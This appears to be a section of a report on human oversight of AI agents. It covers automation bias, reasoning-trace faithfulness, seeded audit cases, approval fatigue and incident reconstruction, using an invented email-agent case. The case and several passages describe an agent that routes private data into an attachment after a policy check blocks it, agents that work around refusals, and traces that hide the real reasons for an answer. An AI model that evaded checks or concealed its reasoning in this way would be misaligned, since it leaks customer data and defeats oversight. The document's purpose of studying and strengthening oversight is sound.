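Early experiments gave designers reason to be cautious about explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable and answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Working with the AI could improve accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. *Is That Clear?* (2026) sums up the study's finding that explanations can increase acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

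EDPS describes an experiment from the same year in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. The clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when the AI recommended the wrong drug with a limited but easily understood explanation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's answer. Their 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, or had to wait for the suggestion, or had to click to see it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they didn't see them immediately, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A deployer that chooses a display by asking operators which they prefer may therefore choose a less effective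 one.

Those studies predate today's language models, whose explanations are far more fluent, but later work has found similar problems. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust in the model depended most on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and many who missed an error reported high trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no evidence that people who consulted a language model were more accurate than the model alone, but they did move less towards its answer when it was wrong.

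The most relevant evidence on agents comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

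The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart traced the agent's process. A cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Participants used each design on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But judging by their comments, several participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, which may help explain the flowchart's low score.

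For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked every requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. They compared it with the existing display on eight tasks, four of which had wrong answers. Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 (77%) with the new display and 35 (73%) with the old one. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain came entirely from correct answers that two participants had rejected with the old display.

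The new display did cut the average time participants took to recognise a wrong answer, from 271 seconds to 230. But when they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the researchers wrote the annotations by hand. The annotations followed the agent's own account, so the display gave a green tick to any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. That may explain much of the false confidence, and it is another reason to build displays from logs and independent checks.

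A display can make checking easier without making people check more. Suppose an operator believes that one draft in 20 is faulty and that a missed fault causes 20 minutes of trouble. A check that reliably finds the fault is then worth up to one minute. If source links cut the checking time from three minutes to 30 seconds, the operator has good reason to check. But if a fluent explanation also persuades the operator that only one draft in 100 is faulty, a check is worth just 12 seconds, and the operator will skip it despite the links. Real operators don't calculate like this, but those interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described something close to it. They checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when the AI had been doing well.

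Explanations therefore seem to help when they make a fault easier to find, and to mislead when they mainly make the output sound more plausible. *Is That Clear?* cites a study that fits this pattern. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. However, both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

Visible failures work better than either. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily recognised faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the defects that passed while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. For the email agent,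 a program that searches outgoing files for labelled private fields and shows a red notice when it finds one would probably prevent more disclosures than a paragraph on why the agent attached the file.

The order in which operators see information may also matter. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people who worked with a language model whose answers contained planted false information. Those who relied on it least tended to read the task carefully at the start, and to work more independently once they had verified the model's response. This does not prove that reading the task first reduces overreliance, because careful people may be more likely both to read closely and to rely less on the model. But it is easy to put the courier's email above the draft, so that the operator knows what the courier asked before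 seeing the agent's answer.

### Reasoning traces as explanations

A model's reasoning trace may omit what actually influenced the result, even though it looks like an ideal explanation because it appears to record the model's thinking.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic made an early measurement of how often a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that changed its answer. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, a reader of the trace would have seen an apparently complete argument that left out the reason for the answer.

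Those models are now old, and the traces of newer ones may be no easier to read. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports lower monitorability, which is roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace. A deployer that upgrades its model should therefore not assume that the new traces will be as informative as the old ones.

Operators may not see the full trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found recorded reasoning in only 11.5% of the programming sessions they studied, and the median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the software had stored summaries. Even a complete and faithful trace helps only if the reader notices its errors, and the participants in *Critical or Compliant?* often missed them.

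The table shows what an operator could reasonably conclude from three possible traces in the email case.

| What the trace contains | What the operator may infer | What the operator may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The check only reads the text, so I will put the data in a file" | The agent may be evading the check. Pause it and report the run | That this was certainly the cause |
| "The courier will find the full record helpful" | This is one possible reason, to compare with the courier's request | That the block had no influence |
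| Nothing about the attachment | Nothing about the agent's reason | That the agent attached the file by accident |

An alarming statement in a trace is thus a good reason to stop the agent, but a trace without one is only weak evidence that the agent should continue. The window should show the trace below the ledger, labeled as the agent's own account. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and pointing out any discrepancy. An operator would then see at once that the agent wrote "send the address only" but attached 14 fields. This would not reveal a hidden reason for an action that matches the stated intention.

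### Testing whether operators understand

Asking operators whether a display is clear mostly measures whether they like it. A better test is whether they can predict what the agent will do, which researchers call simulatability. For the email agent, the deployer could compare the old and new windows as follows:

1. **Choose the moments.** Take 40 points from stored runs just before the agent acts. Make half of them routine and half unusual, such as the moment after a block.
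2. **Check that the agent is predictable.** Restart it ten times from each point in a test account, and replace any point where it does not take the same action at least nine times. Nobody can reliably predict an agent that behaves differently each time.
3. **Divide the moments between the designs.** Each of 24 operators sees 20 moments in the old window and 20 in the new one, with the usual time limit. Half the operators get the two sets the other way round, so that neither design benefits from easier cases.
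4. **Ask for a prediction.** The operator chooses the agent's next action from four options and rates their confidence.

Operators could read the answer in a plan preview, so the questions should require them to predict one step beyond what the window displays. For example, a question could be, "If you remove the customer record, will the agent send the email, write a new draft, attach another file or stop?" The deployer can find the right answer by making that change in the test account.

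Invented results might look like this:

| Correct predictions | Old window | New window |
|---|---|---|
| Routine moments | 88% | 90% |
| Unusual moments | 42% | 70% |
| All moments | 65% | 80% |
| All moments, adjusted for guessing | 13% | 50% |

The score needs this adjustment because some actions are much more common than others. If the agent sends the email in 60% of the test moments, an operator who always answers "send" will score 60% without understanding anything. The adjusted score is (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *s* is the operator's score and *g* is the score from always choosing the most common action. For the old window, this is (0.65 − 0.60)/0.40, or about 13%. Operators score almost the same with both designs in routine moments, so a test with only those moments would have missed most of the benefit.

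Some operators will do well with either window, so the deployer should compare each operator's two scores instead of treating the 480 answers for each window as independent. If 19 of the 24 operators score higher with the new window, the improvement is unlikely to be luck. A split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two windows were equally good.

The deployer needs to compare operators' confidence separately. If operators make fewer wrong predictions with the new window but are much surer of the wrong ones, they may let the remaining faults through without checking. The deployer can also repeat the test with one feature removed at a time to find out which parts of the window are worth the reading time.

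An operator may correctly predict that the agent will send the customer record without recognising that this breaks a rule. Each time operators predict an action, they should therefore also be asked whether the company's rules allow it.

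## Testing how well the person and the AI decide together

A test of understanding does not show how well operators decide, so the deployer also has to test their decisions. The easiest figure to take from a log is the override rate, the share of cases in which the operator rejected or changed what the AI proposed. A manager cannot conclude from a low rate that the AI is good, or from a higher one that the operator is alert.

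### Two operators with the same override rate

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and is right in 900. Operators A and B each review every case with the AI's answers visible, and each overrides 50 answers. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong answers | 30 | 5 |
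| Overrides of right answers | 20 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Right decisions by the pair | 900 + 30 − 20 = 910 (91%) | 900 + 5 − 45 = 860 (86%) |
| Over-reliance | 70 of 100 (70%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Under-reliance | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's 100 wrong answers that the operator accepts. The under-reliance rate is the share of its 900 right answers that the operator rejects. Operator A's result is one percentage point better than if the company had accepted every answer, and Operator B's is four points worse.

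B's overrides are no better than chance. One AI answer in ten is wrong, so reversing 50 answers at random would change about 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones. In yes-or-no work, an operator improves on the AI only if more than half of their overrides are correct. 60% of A's overrides are correct, compared with 10% of B's.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. The officers therefore overrode 5% of recommendations, the same rate as A and B. This is a reason to ask whether they were exercising their own judgement, but an auditor would have to know which recommendations were wrong to tell.

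Counting all errors equally is also a choice. For the email agent, a needless rejection wastes a few minutes, while a disclosure may lose a customer. If operator B were reviewing drafts, B would stop 5 faulty ones and hold up 45 good ones, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection. But rejecting the same number of drafts at random would be just as worthwhile. The auditor should decide how to weigh the errors before seeing the results, and compare the operator with both random rejection and no rejection.

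### The person alone, the AI alone and the pair

An audit needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on comparable cases. Suppose operator A and the AI together get 91% right, which is better than the AI does alone. If operator A would get 85% right alone, the pair does better than either of them. If operator A would get 94% right alone, the AI has made the operator's decisions worse, even though the pair still beats the AI. Auditors can't tell these two situations apart without the operator's own score.

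For the email agent, the auditor can score the AI alone by judging every draft as if the agent had sent it. To score the person alone, the auditor can have operators write replies from the courier's request without seeing a draft. Each operator should get different but comparable cases in each condition, at a normal workload, and whoever judges the emails should not know which condition produced them. The auditor should also compare how long replies take, because an operator who writes every email may make fewer mistakes but answer far fewer couriers.

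A method that takes fewer resources is to have operators decide before they see the AI's answer and then let them revise. EDPS suggests this for detecting automation bias in work that is not urgent. The first decisions measure how well the person does without the AI, and each switch from a right decision to the AI's wrong answer is a direct sign of the bias. But in the experiment with meal ingredients, deciding first made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, so this test may overstate how well the pair does when the person sees the AI's answer first.

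Over-reliance is measured by counting outcomes, and automation bias is one possible cause of it. An operator whose screen hides an attachment will accept a faulty draft even without automation bias. If operators catch 60% of faults in unlabelled drafts but only 30% when the same drafts carry the AI's note "ready to send", the note caused the difference.

In a 2023 experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists but did not disappear. The same paper cites a study in which recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites evidence that people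 can discount an AI when it is right.

### What experiments on joint performance have found

The best-known summary, now historical, is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations so that researchers can combine studies with different measures. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

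When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* notes that the losses came in decision tasks, while pairs gained in creating content. It also notes that the analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether newer systems had closed the gap.

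Later studies suggest that the same pattern holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not show whether the pair did worse than the AI would have done by itself.

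The average gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. In small experiments, "the better of the two" is a hard standard for a pair to meet, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be slightly inflated. The results also varied enormously between studies, so a deployer can't use the average to predict how its own pair will perform. These experiments mostly measure typical performance, whereas a company may employ an approver mainly to prevent a rare disaster.

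Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For the email agent, that might mean the operator chooses which data the courier needs and the agent writes the text. The researchers also found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is compatible with the experiments in which explanations misled people, because if the AI is stronger than the person, an explanation that makes people accept more of its answers will raise the pair's score even though they also accept more of its errors. Both findings are exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

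### Whether human oversight can work

Many policies treat a risky system as acceptable if a person oversees it. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that such policies can legitimise flawed systems. If people cannot reliably catch a system's errors, promising human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should have rejected, and to blame someone else when it fails. He proposed that before agencies rely on a form of human oversight, they produce evidence that people can do it.

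EDPS lists a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight, each with an example. An auditor can turn most of them into tests.

| Mistaken assumption | Example from EDPS | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect heart attacks | Submit unusual cases and count the handovers |
| A decision is not automated if a person makes it | Police in Durham often followed a tool's prediction of reoffending | Compare decisions with and without the prediction |
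| Operators know what to do | Basque police and judges often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence | Ask operators what they would do with sample scores |
| Operators intend to catch errors | Australian staff passed automated debt notices under targets that rewarded volume | Read the targets and interview staff privately |
| Oversight makes up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time and tools to challenge IBM Watson's cancer recommendations | Set a minimum score for the AI alone |

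EDPS adopts four conditions for oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: operators need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override, and the intention to do the job properly. It adds that they need enough time. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides lacked authority, and the email approver who could not see an attachment lacked information. On this view, such failures show that oversight was badly arranged, not that it is useless.

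That reply is reasonable, but the conditions are necessary, not sufficient. In a study that EDPS describes, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. Those who had recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Even an operator with plenty of time and authority may still use them to do what the employer wants.

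The practical disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green would require the agency to show that its overseers catch errors, while a deployer that treats the conditions as a checklist can declare success without measuring anything. Green's approach is better, because measuring whether overseers catch errors is not very difficult.

### Seeded cases

Auditors can measure how many errors an operator catches by seeding cases with known faults, such as faulty drafts mixed in with the email agent's ordinary ones. Airport security has done this for years with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one.

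The faults should resemble those the agent actually makes. The auditor can take them from past incidents, earlier rejections and the list of possible failures. Some should pass the policy check, because only the operator can stop those. Two people who know the rules should independently reach the same answer for each. The set also needs sound drafts that look odd, such as one with a long attachment that the courier actually requested. Otherwise an operator who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

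Operators must not be able to recognise the tests. An operator who looks up the order in a seeded draft and finds nothing will know it is a test, so the draft needs a matching customer record. Test cases should appear throughout the shift, including its last hour. Someone outside the operators' team keeps the list of cases. The log marks each case so that later statistics can leave it out, but in a field that the approval window does not display.

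A missed test case must not cause real harm. The mail server should refuse to send any draft on the list, whatever the operator clicks, and the auditor should first test this block with harmless text. As a second precaution, the recipient's address can lead to a mailbox the company owns. Live testing isn't suitable for all work. A fake scan in a hospital's live queue could delay a real patient, so it is better to test radiologists with archived scans in a separate session, even though they may be more alert there.

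The company should tell operators in advance that there will be seeded cases, but not when, and should show them their own results. The written rule on discipline should also cover these results, because operators will soon reject everything doubtful if the company uses the tests to find people to dismiss.

Suppose an operator catches 42 of 60 seeded errors, or 70%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty in such a share. With *s* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

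(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here that gives (0.732 ± 0.120)/1.064, or about 57% to 80%. The operator has not met the earlier criterion of catching four errors in five, although the result is just compatible with a true rate of 80%. If the agent writes five faulty drafts per thousand, between 1 and 2.1 bad emails per thousand would get past this operator. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 320 cases.

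Even a test of 60 cases takes 20 working days at 300 approvals and three seeded errors a day. The seeded errors also raise the number of faults an operator meets from one or two a day to four or five, which may make the operator more watchful than usual. Spreading the test over six operators with ten cases each is quicker, but the formula then gives too narrow an interval, because the misses may come mostly from one person or one difficult draft.

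### Approvals and interruptions with agents

An agent may ask for approval dozens of times in one task, and the best field data on how people respond come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops).

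Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many serious errors went through without an interruption. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

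Anthropic later ran a large seeded test, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

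Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a model reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so a person clicking through the same prompts would have added very little to the automatic check.

The comparison calls for caution for several reasons. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers' own code was not at risk. Every seeded command was dangerous, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the test. The developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes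 to live systems.

The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many of them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone proves little because most of the prompts are probably harmless. However, the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when time was short. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than trust. Asking people about their oversight has limits too, because Dissanayake and colleagues found in interviews with 12 AI users that people often didn't notice their own lapses.

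Unclear approval prompts cause problems, as do frequent ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

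Fewer prompts do not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing from "allow", "ask" and "never".

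Participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% in the group that judged each one. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Nothing real was at stake, and the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show exactly why the rules did worse.

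People seem to engage more with a decision they can understand as a whole. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of the prompts for single actions, though some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together, and short questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on. A deployer should test both with seeded cases before adopting them, since people can learn to click through questions too.

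The test of an agent should continue after the operator refuses an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents look for other paths after a refusal, much as the email agent moved private data from the text to an attachment. An operator may correctly refuse a draft with a planted error and then approve a reworded version with the same error. The auditor should count the error as caught only if it never reaches the recipient in any form.

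### Routine review between tests

Seeded tests take weeks, so somebody should review ordinary records between them. The email agent runs 2,000 times a day, which is too many to review in full, so the reviewer needs a sample. A random sample gives each run the same chance of selection, and is the only kind that supports a simple estimate of the overall violation rate. A risk-weighted sample includes more of the runs likely to contain violations, such as those with attachments or an earlier block. It finds more violations for the same work, but only in the types of run somebody has identified as risky, so it makes sense to draw both samples.

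The reviewer must correct for the sampling before combining the results. Suppose that 500 of a week's 10,000 runs had a blocked draft. The reviewer checks 200 of those and finds 10 violations (5%), then checks 200 of the other 9,500 and finds one (0.5%). Simply adding the results gives 11 violations in 400 runs, or 2.75%. The correct estimate is 5% of 500 plus 0.5% of 9,500, which is 72.5 violations in 10,000 runs, or about 0.7%.

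Violations may exist even if a sample contains none. If the true violation rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* random records is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean records, a rate of up to about 1% is still plausible, which could mean 20 violations a day for the email agent. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the reviewer needs 3,000 clean records.

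The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who spots only 70% of them has in effect checked 210 records rather than 300, and the limit rises to about 1.4%. The rule also applies to other people's checks. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Finding no errors in all 30 would still leave an error rate of up to 10% possible.

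EDPS points out that sampling usually detects harm only after it has happened, and that people whose cases aren't selected may never learn of an error. EDPS recommends samples that represent all the affected groups, and more scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Some patterns in the log should prompt a closer look before the next sample is due, though each can have an innocent explanation.

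| Warning sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals faster than reading time, such as 9 seconds for 150 words | The operator isn't reading | The operator knows the template and checks only what changed |
| Approval rate climbs during the shift | Fatigue | Difficult requests arrive in the morning |
| Operators grant broad standing permissions | They are avoiding the prompts | The actions really are routine |
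| One operator overrides far more or less than colleagues | Overrides at random, or none at all | A different mix of cases |
| Refused actions return in another form | The agent is working around refusals | The operator asked for a revision |

Standing permissions deserve particular attention because they can change how people oversee the AI without any decision by management. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and Anthropic says that most of these users' rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A deployer may believe that a person approves each action when its operators have, in effect, long since switched to reviewing actions after they run.

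### When auditors use AI themselves

Reviewing thousands of records is tedious, and auditors increasingly use AI for it, forming a human-AI pair of their own. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied how this affects auditors' judgement. Their 71 participants were students, most of them new to this work, who tried to make a shopping assistant fail. Each spent 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI tools. The first tool suggested attacks, the second flagged possible failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafted the report.

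When participants had the tools, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of strategies. But 35 of the 71 participants had no success with or without them. Even attacks that participants wrote themselves succeeded more often when the tools were available (12.9% compared with 4.4%), perhaps because participants had learned from the suggestions. The drawback, described by six participants, was that the suggestions steered their own later ideas.

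Their judgement of the results is more worrying. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the auditor's choice of failure type matched the detector's in 264 of those, or 96%. Participants submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with the tools and 14% without them.

Agreement with a detector is no more informative than a low override rate, because the detector may have been right. But the detector flagged 275 exchanges, while only 51 of the 310 attacks succeeded. An attack counts as successful only if it produces the intended failure, so some of the other flags may have been justified. It is unlikely that nearly all of them were, and some participants complained that the detector flagged harmless replies. The study did not establish the right answer for each exchange, so it cannot give a rate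 of over-reliance. The participants were inexperienced and short of time, and professional auditors may do better.

The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed afterwards wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether an attack would work again after a repair. They also wanted someone to evaluate the auditing tools. An audit team can start by having each auditor record a verdict before seeing the detector's, and by keeping both the AI's draft and the auditor's submitted report. It can also add test records to the auditors' own sample, for example 30 with a known violation and 30 that are unusual but compliant. The team can then report how many of each type the auditors judged correctly with and without the tool.

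## Reconstructing an incident from the record

Seeded cases and samples show how often a human-AI pair fails. When a courier complains that one email contained a customer's date of birth, the auditor has to explain a single run. The work goes best in this order:

1. Stop further harm.
2. Preserve the records, the software versions and people's recollections.
3. Check that nobody has altered the records.
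4. Align the clocks of the different logs.
5. Put machine and human events in one timeline.
6. Mark the gaps.
7. Write down rival explanations.
8. Test them.
9. Assign responsibility.
10. Correct the faults.
11. Check the corrections.

A test may expose a new gap and require the investigator to return to an earlier step. But the company should always finish the tests before it assigns responsibility, because once it has named a culprit, it has little reason to keep looking.

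### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

The company should pause the agent's outgoing mail at once, then ask the courier to delete the file and say who opened it. Pausing the mail is safer than restarting the whole system, which could erase the agent's memory and temporary files. Engineers should take a few minutes to save a copy of the faulty approval window before replacing it, because otherwise nobody can run the old version again.

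Some evidence is soon lost. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The company should therefore write to the model's provider on the first day, asking it to save the data from the run and keep the exact model version available for tests. The operator's memory also fades. An investigator should ask what was on the screen before showing the operator any records, since people easily mistake what they have just read for what they remember.

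Once the hash chain has passed its checks against the outside copy, the investigator can align the clocks. If the mail server's clock were four seconds slow, its entry for the email would read 10:03:17, two seconds before the operator's approval at 10:03:19, and the agent would seem to have sent the email without permission. The investigator can estimate the error from any exchange between the two machines. Suppose that, by the agent's clock, its software handed over the email at 10:03:20.0 and got the server's receipt at 10:03:21.4. The server accepted the email between those times, so if it logged the email at 10:03:17.0, its clock was between 3.0 and 4.4 seconds slow. Other emails from the same hour will narrow the range.

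### One timeline for the agent and the people

The timeline below extends the invented record of run R-4417 in both directions.

| Time | Source | Event | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February, 16:10 | Release log | Version 3.1 of the policy check goes live. Manager P-07 signs a waiver that leaves attachments unchecked until version 3.2 | Whether anyone told the operators |
| 3 March, 10:02:05 | Agent's log | Operator P-12 asks the agent to answer the courier | |
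| 10:02:09 | Agent's log | The agent retrieves the whole customer record | |
| 10:02:32 | Policy check | The check blocks draft 1 because of private data in the text | |
| 10:02:47 | Agent's log | The agent rewrites the text and attaches the customer record | Why. The company stored no reasoning trace |
| 10:02:48 | Policy check | Draft 2 passes. The check does not examine the attachments | |
| 10:03:10 | Saved screen | The approval window opens, showing neither the customer record nor the earlier block | |
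| 10:03:19 | Approval log | P-12 approves | How much of the text P-12 read |
| 10:03:21 | Mail server | The email leaves with both attachments | |
| 4 March, 9:15 | Courier's complaint | The courier reports the disclosure | Who else opened the file |
| 4 March, 9:40 | Incident log | The company pauses the agent's outgoing mail | How many similar emails left before the pause |

The first row, from eleven days before the email, may matter most for assigning responsibility. An investigator who starts with the operator's request would miss it.

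The last column shows the gaps in the records. The timeline should contain only what the records support. A plausible story about the 15 seconds between the block and the second draft, such as "the agent decided to get round the check", belongs in a separate list of explanations to test.

Missing entries are more dangerous than visible gaps, because the remaining entries can still form a sensible account.

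| What the record lacks | What an investigator would probably conclude | What the company would probably repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent moved blocked data into a file, the check ignored files, and the window did not display this one | The check, the window and the agent's access to whole records |
| The blocked draft | The agent attached an unnecessary file by mistake | The agent's instructions |
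| The approver's screen | The operator approved a visible customer record in nine seconds | The operator, with a warning or more training |

If either entry were missing, the company would make a change, think the matter was settled, and leave at least one fault in place. If the screen entry is missing, the finding on the attachment rule should be "undecidable", unless a saved copy of version 2.4 of the window shows what it left out. If the blocked draft entry is missing, the investigator can rerun the request many times with the same check connected. If the check blocked the draft in 70 of 100 runs, an unlogged block on 3 March would be likely but not proven.

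### When only the text survives

Sometimes no logs are left at all. Nian and colleagues point out that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and other systems, which strips away the data about where it came from. They propose that every agent system come with an "Auditability Card" containing six disclosures, the last of which covers what happens when logs are missing. They say that Aegis, the tool-call recorder some of them helped build, has no built-in recovery for this case.

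*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, offers a partial remedy for text written by several agents. The method places a hidden signal in the text as each agent writes it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among likely candidates, and each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choices. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against each key, averaging over many tokens because a single one reveals very little. The auditor marks a boundary between two agents where the best-fitting key changes.

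In tests with four to six agents, the hidden-signal method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. The best method without a hidden signal reached 76.6%, and language models guessing from the text alone stayed below 33%.

A separate, harder test was to name the agent whose mistake caused a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues got this right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure, when the transcript included the agents' names. After they removed all the names, accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45% with the hidden signals and at most 4.17% without them. The signals improved accuracy, but a method that names the wrong agent about three times out of four can only suggest where to look.

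The method also requires every agent to cooperate when the text is written. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and the tests did not cover attempts to remove or forge it. The method assigns every stretch of text to one of the agents, so it cannot label a sentence as typed by an operator.

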